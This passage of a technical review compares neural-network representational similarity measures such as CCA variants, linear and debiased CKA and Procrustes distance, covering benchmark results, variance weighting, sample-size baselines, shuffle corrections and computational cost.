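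They repeated the test on the encoders of their ten Transformer translation models. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, so guessing would succeed about 8% of the time. Each sublayer normalizes its input, rescales every channel by a learned factor, applies attention or feed-forward processing, and adds the result to its original input. The table gives the percentage of layers that each score matched correctly, with one column for the activity after each of these steps.

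| Score | Image networks | Transformers, after normalizing | After rescaling | After attention or feed-forward | After adding the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| SVCCA (mean squared) | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
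| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |

On the image networks, linear CKA matched layers almost perfectly, and PWCCA did no better than guessing. Mean CCA did much worse than guessing because it regularly rated some wrong layer as more similar than the right one. SVCCA, which drops the lowest-variance directions, reached only 15.1% accuracy with the usual 99% threshold, and no other threshold that Kornblith and colleagues tried revealed the layer structure.

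On the Transformers, however, every measure did far better than chance, and mean squared CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. If CCA failed on the image networks mainly because it weights low-variance directions equally, that weighting should have hurt it here too. The two tests also differ in layer width and amount of data. The Transformer layers all have the same width, typically 512 or 1,024 units in models of that period, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens. The first layer of the image networks produces 16 channels at each of 32 × 32 positions, or 16,384 numbers per image, for only 50,000 training images. Later layers are much narrower. CCA can overfit when a layer is very wide, and such a layer can also contain much of the information in a narrower one, so it may score highly against every other layer. This probably explains much of CCA's failure on the image networks,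 though no experiment has isolated the effect.

The Transformer results give some evidence that variance is informative. The learned rescaling raised linear CKA's accuracy from 78.6% to 95.6%, so the scales that training gives to different channels help identify a layer. But weighting by variance was not enough by itself, since the linear CKA formula without the division by overall size matched only 22.2% of the layers in the image networks. A nonlinear version of CKA also matched 98.1% of the Transformer layers at the last of the four points, compared with 73.6% for linear CKA.

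### Testing on held-out data

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, point out that Kornblith and colleagues fitted and evaluated the flexible scores on the same examples, so the failures may reflect overfitting rather than flexibility itself. Avitan and Golan cite a later study by Han and colleagues, who used cross-validated regression to identify which network had produced a set of activations. Regression identified most of the networks but not all, while linear CKA always ranked the correct one highest. When Han and colleagues removed the correct network from the candidates, regression was somewhat less likely than CKA to choose one from the wrong family.

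Those activations contained no noise. To test a more realistic case, Avitan and Golan used 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They fitted a linear transformation of each of 20 vision models to these judgments and adjusted each model so that its simulated answers varied as much as people's do. They then generated new answers from one model, refitted all 20 from scratch, and tested how well each predicted the answers on held-out images. Even with millions of training examples, the model that generated the answers predicted them best less than 80% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

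Cross-validation doesn't remove the problem, because a linear transformation can change a model's geometry so much that another model fits the data equally well or better. Avitan and Golan did not test CCA, but it allows similarly flexible transformations of both representations, so the concern probably applies to it too.

### Three powers of variance

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out how steeply two of the scores discount faint directions. They took recordings from monkeys' brains, replaced one principal component with random noise of the same variance, and compared the altered recording with the original. If λₖ is the variance of the replaced component, then approximately

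- rotation-only cosine = 1 − λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)
- linear CKA = 1 − λₖ² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The measured scores followed these formulas closely in all five recordings. The same reasoning gives 1 − 1/p for mean CCA with p components, because one canonical correlation drops to 0 and the others remain 1. For example, suppose a representation has three components with 80%, 15% and 5% of the variance:

| Component replaced by noise | Mean CCA | Rotation-only cosine | Linear CKA |
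|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of variance | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 15% of variance | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 5% of variance | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.996 |

In effect, mean CCA weights all components equally, the rotation-only cosine weights each by its variance, and linear CKA weights each by its variance squared. Linear CKA hardly changes when noise replaces both of the weaker components, which together hold a fifth of the variance. One can reject CCA's equal weights without adopting linear CKA, because other measures, such as the rotation-only cosine, reduce the weight of low-variance components less sharply.

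### Comparing scores with function

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) that a good similarity score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and stay steady under other changes. They first ran two simple checks on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 units.

One check compared models that differed only in their random seed. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own model. Linear CKA did better, with the two seventh layers closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same model. Under Procrustes distance, the two matching layers were closer only when the layers compared within a model were four or five steps apart.

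In the other check, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance, and trained a linear classifier on the rest to tell positive from negative movie reviews. Accuracy was 80% with the whole layer, and chance was 50%. They counted a deletion as detected by a given measure once the truncated layer was farther from the original than two models with different seeds typically are from each other. PWCCA detected the change after they had deleted about 55% of the components, when accuracy had fallen to 75%. Procrustes distance detected it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and linear CKA at 97%, with about 23 of the 768 components left and accuracy at 63%.

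The low-variance components of this layer therefore contain information that a linear classifier can use, and linear CKA does not detect the loss of nearly all of them. PWCCA does detect it, but only if its average includes the deleted directions, each with a correlation of 0. The truncated layer lies entirely within the original, so all its canonical correlations with the original are 1, and averaging those alone would give a score of 1.

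Ding and colleagues then turned these checks into a more general test. From a set of representations, they chose the one with the highest accuracy on some task as a reference. For each of the others, they recorded the gap in accuracy from the reference and the distance from it under each score. The rank correlation between the accuracy gaps and a score's distances is 1 if both put the representations in the same order.

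| What varied | Task | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Review sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Review sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
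| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Linear CKA does best when the differences come mainly from depth, and PWCCA does best when they come from deleted components or fine-tuning seeds. Procrustes distance is never last and has the highest average, though the averages are close: 0.58, compared with 0.56 for linear CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. None of the scores is much use for the last two tasks.

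The fine-tuning result also weakens the premise of the layer-matching test. The 100 copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned with different seeds, performed similarly on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All the scores reflected part of this difference even when computed only from activity on ordinary sentences, and PWCCA did so best at most layers. A score that separates networks with different seeds may therefore reflect a real difference in behavior.

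This evidence supports discounting low-variance directions less than linear CKA does, but not weighting all directions equally. PWCCA already gives less weight to directions that account for little activity, and Ding and colleagues chose it for their main results because it did far better than mean CCA or mean squared CCA. They suggest that random starting weights add noise mostly to unimportant components, and that CCA gives these components too much weight. They could not compute PWCCA for their image networks, which had more dimensions than there were test images.

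### Data built to score high

Ding and colleagues started from trained models, whereas Cloos and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity score with a brain recording. Along the way, they tested whether a classifier could decode the variables of the animal's task from the artificial data. If a score can approach 1 before a classifier can decode the task variables, a high score is weak evidence that a model represents the task as the brain does.

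In two of the five recordings, monkeys watched colored moving dots and judged either their color or their motion, depending on a cue. Cloos and colleagues tried to decode which rule was in force. For a recording from the frontal eye field, a region that helps control gaze, data optimized for linear CKA scored close to the maximum, but the rule was still harder to decode from them than from the real neurons. The same was true of data optimized for plain regression without held-out tests and for some versions of ridge regression with held-out tests.

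The order in which the optimization picked up components helps explain this. The artificial data acquired the highest-variance component first, whichever score Cloos and colleagues used. It acquired weaker components at much lower scores with angular Procrustes than with linear CKA. They saw nearly the same pattern when they replaced the recordings with random data that had the same variances, so the spread of variance largely determines what a given score means.

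No single cutoff for a good score worked across recordings. The rule was decodable at angular Procrustes scores above 0.5 in a recording from the prefrontal cortex, but only above 0.8 in one from the frontal eye field. Jointly optimizing angular Procrustes and linear CKA scores for the frontal eye field recording showed that a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but Procrustes scores could vary widely when CKA was high.

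Cloos and colleagues did not test CCA, but their prefrontal data illustrate the effect of equal weighting. They kept 448 principal components, enough to explain 99% of the variance. Mean CCA would give each component about 0.2% of the total weight, so the ten highest-variance components together would get little more than 2%. When the researchers decoded the rule from the real neurons, leaving out the lowest-variance components slightly improved accuracy. Those components therefore seem to hold more noise than signal for that variable, although other relatively weak components may still matter.

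An artificial network without built-in randomness gives the same activity every time it receives the same input, so its low-variance directions are not measurement noise, though they may be useless. In a brain recording, such directions can also be measurement noise. The case for counting them is therefore stronger for networks than for brains.

### Strong directions that do nothing

High variance doesn't guarantee importance either. Davari and colleagues retrained an image classifier to keep its original outputs while producing a chosen pattern of linear CKA between its layers. The original network classified 85.9% of images correctly, compared with 85.5% for a version whose layers were all highly similar and 85.4% for one whose layers were all dissimilar. Versions whose grid of layer similarities looked like a Christmas tree or a carrot scored between 85.3% and 85.7%.

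They had not specified how the network should produce these patterns. In the version with highly similar layers, a plot of the last hidden layer showed that part of one class had moved far away from everything else. This created a lot of variance but had little effect on classification. The same weakness allows a single distant example to dominate linear CKA.

A high score can also mislead. The early layers of three networks had fairly high linear CKA with each other, although one network had learned the correct labels, one had memorized random labels and one was untrained. The layers' filters looked very different, and linear classifiers trained on their activity confirmed that the layers were not equally useful.

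These results count against giving extreme weight to the strongest directions, but they don't favor CCA. Davari and colleagues did not try to manipulate CCA. Adding faint copies of another layer's signals would raise it just as artificially, since the next layer could ignore them. They also caution that the changes that cause trouble for linear CKA may never arise in many applications. The risk is greatest when researchers don't know how a model was trained.

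### Separating families of models

Researchers have also judged scores by standards other than layer matching and accuracy gaps. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) combines six tests and covers 24 scores, 14 architectures and seven datasets. Two of the tests compare similarity with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a score can distinguish networks trained with different proportions of random labels, different misleading shortcuts in the data, or different alterations to the inputs. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get farther apart. The benchmark includes CCA only as SVCCA and PWCCA, so it does not test equal weighting across all directions.

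The choice of standard matters because each one requires a similarity measure to detect different things. A network trained on random labels and one trained on correct labels might differ mainly in their highest-variance directions, while two networks with the same accuracy might differ in low-variance ones. Klabunde and colleagues combine several tests because they accept that there is no general ground truth for similarity.

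Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, used family resemblance as the standard. They compared 35 vision models, all trained on the same collection of photographs, and grouped them by architecture and training method. For each score they calculated

d′ = (average similarity within families − average similarity between families) / spread,

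where the spread is the square root of the average of the two variances. A larger d′ means that the score separates the families more clearly.

| Score | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching of individual units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Among the scores that fit a map between models, those with more flexible maps separate model families less well. Soft matching separates them best, followed by rotation, regression, and finally the two CCA scores. Wu and colleagues attribute CCA's last place to its invariance, which removes the geometric differences between families.

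The comparison is not entirely fair to CCA, though. Wu and colleagues list their soft matching, Procrustes and regression scores as cross-validated, but not their CCA scores. They left SVCCA and PWCCA out of a second test, on brain scans of people looking at 1,000 photographs, because the large number of voxels had inflated the results. Wide layers may have inflated the CCA scores for the vision models too, which would make the model families harder to tell apart. Wu and colleagues also used the alternative PWCCA weights, which don't discount low-variance directions if the canonical variables have equal variance, so the result is little evidence about the original PWCCA.

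It is also unclear whether a good score must separate architecture families. Different architectures may learn much the same linearly readable information but arrange it differently, in which case a score that ignores the arrangement would be right to find them similar. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the weak separation reflects such convergence, the demands of the shared task or the limits of the methods. When they combined the scores by reinforcing the relations that several had in common, d′ rose to 12.42, so the individual scores seem to capture partly different information.

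### Which tasks matter

Harvey and colleagues describe the disagreement in terms of how downstream decoders use the representations. Mean squared CCA and linear CKA both measure the agreement between decoders of X and Y, averaged over the same random targets. They differ only in the penalty on the decoders, which falls on strong output in CCA and on large weights in linear CKA. This changes which targets dominate the average.

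In the worked example, X = [x₁, x₂] and Y = [10u, 0.1x₂], where u is a noisy copy of x₁. Under either penalty, the outputs of the two readers have a cosine of 1 if the target is x₂ alone and 0.8 if it is x₁ alone. For these targets, the choice of penalty does not change the direction of the output.

The choice of penalty greatly affects the size of the output for x₂, because the penalty on weights leaves the reader of Y with almost none. The choice also matters for targets that need both signals. For an equal mixture of x₁ and x₂, the cosine is 0.91 with the penalty on output but 0.57 with the penalty on weights, which leaves the reader of Y with little output except u.

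A researcher who knows which tasks matter can avoid averaging over random ones. Harvey and colleagues show that, for any distribution of targets,

average agreement = tr(K_X K_z K_Y),

where K_z contains the expected product of the target's values for each pair of examples. K_X and K_Y are the tables of similarities between examples, adjusted for the chosen penalty. Random targets make K_z the identity matrix. Putting one known target into K_z instead gives the agreement on that target. The same framework gives the best and worst cases over all targets of length 1. In the worked example with CCA's penalty, agreement ranges from 1, for x₂, to −0.08, for a target on which the two readers' outputs slightly oppose each other.

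How finely a task divides the examples also matters. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither adds any information about the answer once the other is known. They prove that representations that are similar for a detailed task are also similar for any coarser version of it. For example, two networks that are similar for naming dog breeds are also similar for telling dogs from cats, provided that the breed determines the answer. The reverse doesn't hold, because two networks can be similar for telling dogs from cats while only one distinguishes spaniels from terriers.

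Suppose two networks both separate dogs from cats along a high-variance direction. One also separates breeds along several low-variance directions, while the other's low-variance directions carry unrelated signals. Linear CKA will be high and mean CCA much lower. The high CKA score is more informative for a study of how networks recognize dogs, but it would hide the relevant difference in a study of breeds.

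Almudévar and Ortega add that similarity depends on the reader's abilities, since two representations may differ for a restricted reader even when a more flexible reader can extract the same information from both. Full whitening assumes a reader that can amplify any signal, however faint, without penalty. This assumption is reasonable for a linear classifier with plenty of clean data, but poor for a neuron that has to pick a weak signal out of noisy inputs.

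## How much data whitening needs

Whitening requires an accurate estimate of every direction, including those with little variance. With too few examples, the low-variance directions are largely sampling noise, and CCA can match the noise in one representation to the noise in the other. In the example from the start, with a layer of 512 units and 10,000 images, if the second network's activity were random numbers unrelated to the first, mean squared CCA would still be about 0.05, mean CCA would be about 0.19, and the best-matched pair of signals would correlate at about 0.44.

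### Why unrelated signals match

Suppose we try to reproduce one signal, recorded for n examples, as a weighted sum of p₂ columns of random numbers. Centering leaves n − 1 values free to vary, and each column gives us one weight to choose. If p₂ = n − 1, we can reproduce the signal exactly, just as we can solve n − 1 equations with n − 1 unknowns. We can still reproduce part of it with fewer columns.

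Centered signals lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and Y's columns span p₂ of them. If a signal of length 1 points in a random direction, the squares of its n − 1 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/(n − 1). Y therefore explains p₂/(n − 1) of the signal's variance on average.

Mean squared CCA averages this share over the whitened columns of X, so its null baseline for unrelated Gaussian data is

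p₂/(n − 1), as long as p₂ is at most n − 1.

The formula does not depend on the width of the smaller representation. It also holds for real data of any distribution if we shuffle the rows of Y relative to those of X and average over all possible shuffles. Unpenalized linear predictivity of X from Y has the same baseline when we fit and test on the same examples.

Linear CKA does not whiten, and its average over all shuffles is

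√(γ_X γ_Y)/(n − 1),

where γ_X and γ_Y are the participation ratios (effective numbers of dimensions) of the two tables. For d unrelated Gaussian columns of equal variance, the participation ratio in a sample is about (n − 1)d/(n + d). It is below d because sampling noise makes the observed variances unequal. With equal widths, the baseline is then about d/(n + d).

The table gives the baselines for two unrelated Gaussian representations of 1,001 examples. The values for mean CCA and the largest canonical correlation come from random matrix theory, which gives their typical values for large matrices.

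| Width of each representation | Mean squared CCA | Mean CCA | Largest canonical correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Linear CKA's baseline is highest when all directions have equal variance. In real activity, a few directions often account for most of the variance. If both tables had a participation ratio of 20, linear CKA's baseline would be 0.02 at all three widths. CCA's baselines would stay the same, because whitening always gives every direction equal variance.

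These baselines help explain the layer-matching results of Kornblith and colleagues. The first layer of their image networks has 16,384 columns, so with 50,000 images, its mean squared CCA with any narrower, unrelated layer would average 0.33. The average between two unrelated copies of the 64-unit pooling layer would be 0.001. Chance alone therefore makes the widest layer more likely to appear to be the best match. For the translation models, on which CCA did well, the baseline is below 0.014 even with 1,024 units. Because the layers in these tests were related, the baselines show how strong the effect could be, but not how much of CCA's failure on the image networks it caused.

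### When perfect matches are unavoidable

Two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space always share at least a line. Similarly, two column spans of dimensions p₁ and p₂ in a space of n − 1 dimensions share at least p₁ + p₂ − (n − 1) dimensions. Every signal in the shared part belongs to both representations, so each shared dimension gives a canonical correlation of exactly 1.

With too few examples, some canonical correlations equal 1 even when the representations are unrelated. For example, with four images and two units in each representation, the centered signals lie in a three-dimensional space. The two representations then share at least 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 dimension, which gives one perfect canonical correlation. With 1,001 examples and two layers of 600 units, at least 200 of the 600 canonical correlations equal 1. Once the wider representation has rank n − 1, where n is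 the number of examples, all of them do.

Beyond that point, the raw score can fall again. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, mean CCA between unrelated representations peaked when the width d was close to n, then declined in proportion to n/d. Dividing the sum of the correlations by the number of columns instead of the rank would produce this pattern, because at most n − 1 correlations can equal 1. A moderate score from a very wide layer is therefore not evidence that the sample was large enough.

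### The width theorem

Kornblith and colleagues proved that every score invariant to invertible linear maps has this problem, so averaging the canonical correlations differently does not help. Let X and Y be representations with n examples, p columns and rank n, which requires p to be at least n. If a score s does not change when an invertible linear map is applied to its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for any third representation Z.

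The proof constructs a map from X to Y:

1. The n rows of X are linearly independent, so we can add p − n further rows to make an invertible square matrix X′.
2. We extend Y to an invertible matrix Y′ in the same way.
3. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible, and XA = Y.
4. Because s ignores A, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Centered data have a rank of at most n − 1, so the same argument applies once both representations reach that rank. With three images and two units, for example, each representation is a triangle in the plane. An invertible linear map can turn any centered triangle into any other, as long as neither has all three points on a line. A score that is unchanged by such maps is therefore the same whether two images are close together and the third is far away, or all three are equally far apart.

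Some convolutional networks have more units in a layer than there are images in their training set. An invariant score would then need more examples than the network learned from, which Kornblith and colleagues find somewhat unnatural. The theorem concerns only finite samples, so it doesn't show that CCA would describe two systems poorly given unlimited inputs. Researchers can usually run more text through a language model, but they often can't collect thousands more responses from a brain.

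### Shuffling to find the zero point

Gröger and colleagues estimate the baseline from the data instead of from a formula. Their procedure works for any similarity score with a maximum of 1:

1. Calculate the score for the two representations.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation and calculate the score again. Do this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including the original, and take the value τ at the 95th percentile.
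4. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

The correction keeps a perfect score at 1 and shifts the score expected by chance to zero. In simulations with both Gaussian and heavy-tailed noise, raw linear CKA rose with the ratio of width to examples, while the corrected score stayed at zero.

Width also inflates the score when the representations really are related. Suppose two representations have 1,000 columns each, every column correlates at 0.5 with its counterpart, and the columns are otherwise unrelated. Linear CKA is 0.25 with unlimited data but about 0.625 with 1,000 examples. The baseline is 0.50, so rescaling gives the correct value, (0.625 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.25. The actual procedure gives a slightly lower value because τ is a little above the average shuffled score. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in this kind of example, linear CKA approaches 1 as the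 width grows and the number of examples stays fixed, whatever the true similarity.

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. This inflates the score further, because two 12-layer networks give 144 chances for a high score and two 24-layer networks give 576. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum still leaves some inflation. Gröger and colleagues instead apply the same shuffle to all layers, record the maximum score for each shuffle, and compare the maximum from the unshuffled data with these values.

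They used this method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), the idea that networks develop increasingly similar representations as they become more capable, even when some process images and others process text. The test used 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, with ratios of width to number of examples from 0.19 to 8. At a ratio of 8, two unrelated Gaussian representations of equal width would have a linear CKA of about 0.89.

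The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. The Procrustes row covers only 48 pairs, all with vision models from the DINOv2 family.

| Score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of each item's ten nearest neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |

SVCCA's upward trend also disappeared in the DINOv2 comparison, although Gröger and colleagues show this only in a graph. In their simulations, width had little effect on SVCCA because they kept a small, fixed number of components. The search over layers may therefore explain more of SVCCA's original trend than width does.

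The correction removed most of the evidence that overall geometry becomes more similar as models improve. All 204 pairs still scored above chance, so there is still evidence that the models are similar. More capable models did have more neighbors in common for each item, and the score that measures this has a baseline of only about 0.01 at any width.

### Debiased CKA

Linear CKA can also be corrected without shuffling. The diagonal of each table of dot products contains each example's product with itself. These entries are always positive, and in a wide representation they tend to be much larger than the others. Shuffling the examples reorders the diagonal entries but keeps them on the diagonal, so two unrelated tables still resemble each other. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the centering to match.

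Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random table of 1,024 examples and 1,024 columns with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range, according to an approximation they cite. Debiased CKA stayed near zero.

They then compared two image networks with brain scans of three people who had seen 720 of the images, and repeated the comparison with the order of the images shuffled and with random numbers. The primary visual cortex alone had about 1,000 voxels per person, more than there were images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the true order than for shuffled ones. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled and random data, and small but positive for the true order in several visual areas. It also recovered the known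 match between the order of network layers and the order of visual areas. For recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, ordinary CKA was high in every condition, while debiased CKA showed no similarity.

Shuffled scans also scored differently from random numbers, even when the random numbers had the same mean and spread for each voxel. Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA responds to a general pattern typical of brain data. A simpler explanation follows from the shuffling formula. Shuffling preserves the correlations between voxels, and therefore the scans' participation ratio. Independent random numbers have a higher participation ratio because they lack these correlations, so the two should have different baselines even if CKA detects nothing specific to brains.

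### Too few neurons

While too few examples make unrelated systems look similar, recording too few neurons can hide a real similarity. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* analyzes this error for linear CKA and for a version of SVCCA that keeps ten components from each representation. With few neurons, the principal components of the recording are mixtures of the brain area's true components. Weaker components mix more, so their match with a model disappears first.

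Too little data can reverse the ranking of two models. In one simulation, the first model matched the brain's three strongest components and the second matched the next three. The second model had a higher total similarity, but the first scored higher with 200 stimuli and only 30 neurons.

The problem comes from comparing a limited number of components. Given enough stimuli, full CCA that divides by the smaller width would still give a score of 1 to a model that contains the whole brain area.

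Debiasing does not correct for missing neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is on average about

true CKA / √[(1 + (γ_a − 1)/Q_a)(1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b)].

Here Q_a and Q_b are the numbers of recorded neurons, and γ_a and γ_b are the participation ratios of the full populations. Suppose a brain area has a participation ratio of 100, and we compare it with a model in which we can observe every unit. A true CKA of 0.60 would appear as 0.25 with 20 recorded neurons, 0.43 with 100 and 0.57 with 1,000.

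For a given recording, the factor from missing neurons is the same for every fully observed model, so by this formula it should not change the average ranking of models by CKA. But it distorts comparisons between brain areas that differ in number of neurons or participation ratio. Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that corrects for both few stimuli and few neurons by also removing the terms that pair a neuron with itself.

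*Spectral Analysis* instead infers the similarity of the full populations by assuming that the variances of the true components fall off as a power of their rank. In a simulation with identical populations, this method recovered a similarity close to 1 from about 20 neurons. When applied to 20 of 103 neurons recorded in V2, an area of visual cortex, it raised the models' scores and changed the order of some of them. This test shows the size of the correction but not its accuracy, because the similarity for all of V2 is unknown.

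### How many examples are enough

The most specific guidance comes from studies that use CCA to relate people's brain scans to their behavior. Each person is one example, and researchers divide the number of examples by the total number of features in both tables. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, found that a typical study has about five examples per feature. A review, *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders*, gives a recommended minimum of ten and mentions stricter thresholds of 42 and 50. It finds that most of the studies it covers have fewer than ten.

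The baselines show what these rules achieve. The table assumes two unrelated Gaussian representations of equal, fairly large width.

| Examples per feature | Mean squared CCA | Largest canonical correlation | Examples for two 512-unit layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 5,120 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 10,240 |
| 42 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 43,008 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 51,200 |

With five examples per feature, a first canonical correlation of 0.6 could be pure chance. Ten per feature is tolerable for comparing similar layers by a mean squared score, but not for a claim about the single best-matched pair of signals.

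Helmer and colleagues simulated data with one true correlation between the tables. The required sample size grew with the number of features and shrank as the true correlation rose. Small samples also gave unreliable weights, which are used to identify the features behind the relationship. When the true correlation was 0.3, the weights from separate small samples were almost completely different. In real data, about 1,000 people were too few for stable weights, but 20,000 were enough.

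*Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* (Wang, McPherson and colleagues, 2026) reached a lower figure using brain scans and cognitive tests from up to 40,514 people. With 50 people, the first canonical correlation averaged 1.00 on the data used for fitting and −0.03 on new people. About 500 people were enough to give a correlation clearly above chance on new data and a recognizable pattern of important features. But the gap between the correlations on fitted and new data came close to zero only with more than 1,000 people.

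The required sample size also depended on who took part. The analysis reached a correlation of 0.24 on new data with 487 participants who had a history of psychoactive substance use, but it took 1,116 healthy participants to reach the same correlation. The figures of 500 and 20,000 come from different data and standards of success, so neither is a general rule.

These studies mostly examine one strong relationship, but a comparison of networks usually averages hundreds of canonical correlations. For mean squared CCA, a researcher can choose the sample size more directly from the baseline. Keeping the baseline below 0.05 requires about 20 examples for each column of the wider representation, and keeping it below 0.01 requires about 100. If the wider representation is a layer of 4,096 units, these limits require roughly 82,000 and 410,000 examples.

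### What each remedy gives up

When more examples are not available, a researcher can truncate, penalize, test on new data or correct by shuffling.

Truncation, as in SVCCA, reduces the number of columns before whitening. Keeping 20 principal components on each side with 1,001 examples lowers the baseline of mean squared CCA to 0.02, however wide the original layers were. But the measure is then no longer fully invariant, and it misses any signal outside those components. Keeping enough components to explain 99% of the variance lowers the baseline less reliably than keeping a fixed number, because it may require hundreds of components.

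Ridge penalties shrink faint directions without removing them. If a direction has squared length λ and the penalty is κ, it counts as only λ/(λ + κ) of a dimension. Suppose two layers each have 100 directions with λ = 100κ and 900 with λ = κ/100. With 1,001 examples, mean squared CCA has a baseline of 1.00, while linear CKA after this partial whitening has a baseline of about 0.12. The result depends on κ, and Kornblith and colleagues note that choosing κ by cross-validation would still leave a score biased by the sample size.

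Held-out CCA finds the weights on one set of examples and measures the correlations on another. Unrelated signals then correlate at zero on average, so this test exposes overfitting directly. But it underestimates real relationships, because the weights contain errors from the fitting sample. Helmer and colleagues found that cross-validated correlations were too low by about as much as ordinary ones were too high. Held-out CCA therefore measures how much of the relationship a researcher can learn from a sample of that size. The width theorem also still applies. If the layers have more neurons than the fitting sample has examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and choosing between them requires a penalty or another rule that depends on the coordinates.

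Shuffling is the only one of the four that keeps full invariance, because it leaves the score unchanged and only moves its zero point. It therefore still fails when both layers have rank n − 1, since every shuffle scores 1, like the original, and there is nothing left to rescale. With smaller layers, it can set a weak but real similarity to zero if the score falls below the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. Shuffling also requires the examples to be interchangeable. Words from the same sentence or frames from the same video resemble each other, so Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve such groups, for instance by moving whole blocks of examples.

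## What whitening costs to compute

CCA's need for more examples also increases the computation it requires. On the same examples, mean CCA takes only about two and a half times as many operations as linear CKA, and most of that difference disappears when a study compares many networks. Some researchers cite the amount of computation as a reason to avoid CCA. *MIPIC* (2026), which trains text embeddings of adjustable length, describes CCA as computationally demanding for very high-dimensional activations and CKA as more efficient.

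### Counting the operations

Suppose X and Y each have n examples and p features, with n at least p, and count each addition or multiplication as one operation. The matrix XᵀY has p² entries, and each is a sum of n products, so computing it takes about 2np² operations. XᵀX takes half as many because it is symmetric.

The usual way to whiten X is to factor it as X = QR, where the columns of Q are uncorrelated and have length 1, and R is triangular. In outline, the method goes through the columns of X in order, removes from each the part that earlier columns explain, and scales what is left to length 1. Standard algorithms do this in about 4np² − (4/3)p³ operations. Finding the singular values of a p × p matrix takes about (8/3)p³ operations.

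The scores combine these steps as follows:

- Linear CKA computes XᵀX, YᵀY and XᵀY, and sums the squares of their entries.
- Procrustes distance computes XᵀY and its singular values.
- Linear predictivity of X from Y whitens Y, computes Q_YᵀX and sums the squares.
- Mean squared CCA whitens both representations, computes Q_XᵀQ_Y and sums the squares.
- Mean CCA does the same but replaces the sum of squares with the singular values.

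Mean squared CCA can be computed without the singular values because the squared entries of a matrix have the same sum as its squared singular values. The table gives operation counts in trillions for 10,000 examples and 4,096 features, a common width for a language model. Because of rounding, the parts don't always add up to the total.

| Score | Whitening | Products | Singular values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
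| Procrustes distance | – | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Linear CKA | – | 0.67 | – | 0.67 |
| Linear predictivity, one direction | 0.58 | 0.34 | – | 0.92 |
| Mean squared CCA | 1.16 | 0.34 | – | 1.49 |
| Mean CCA | 1.16 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 1.68 |

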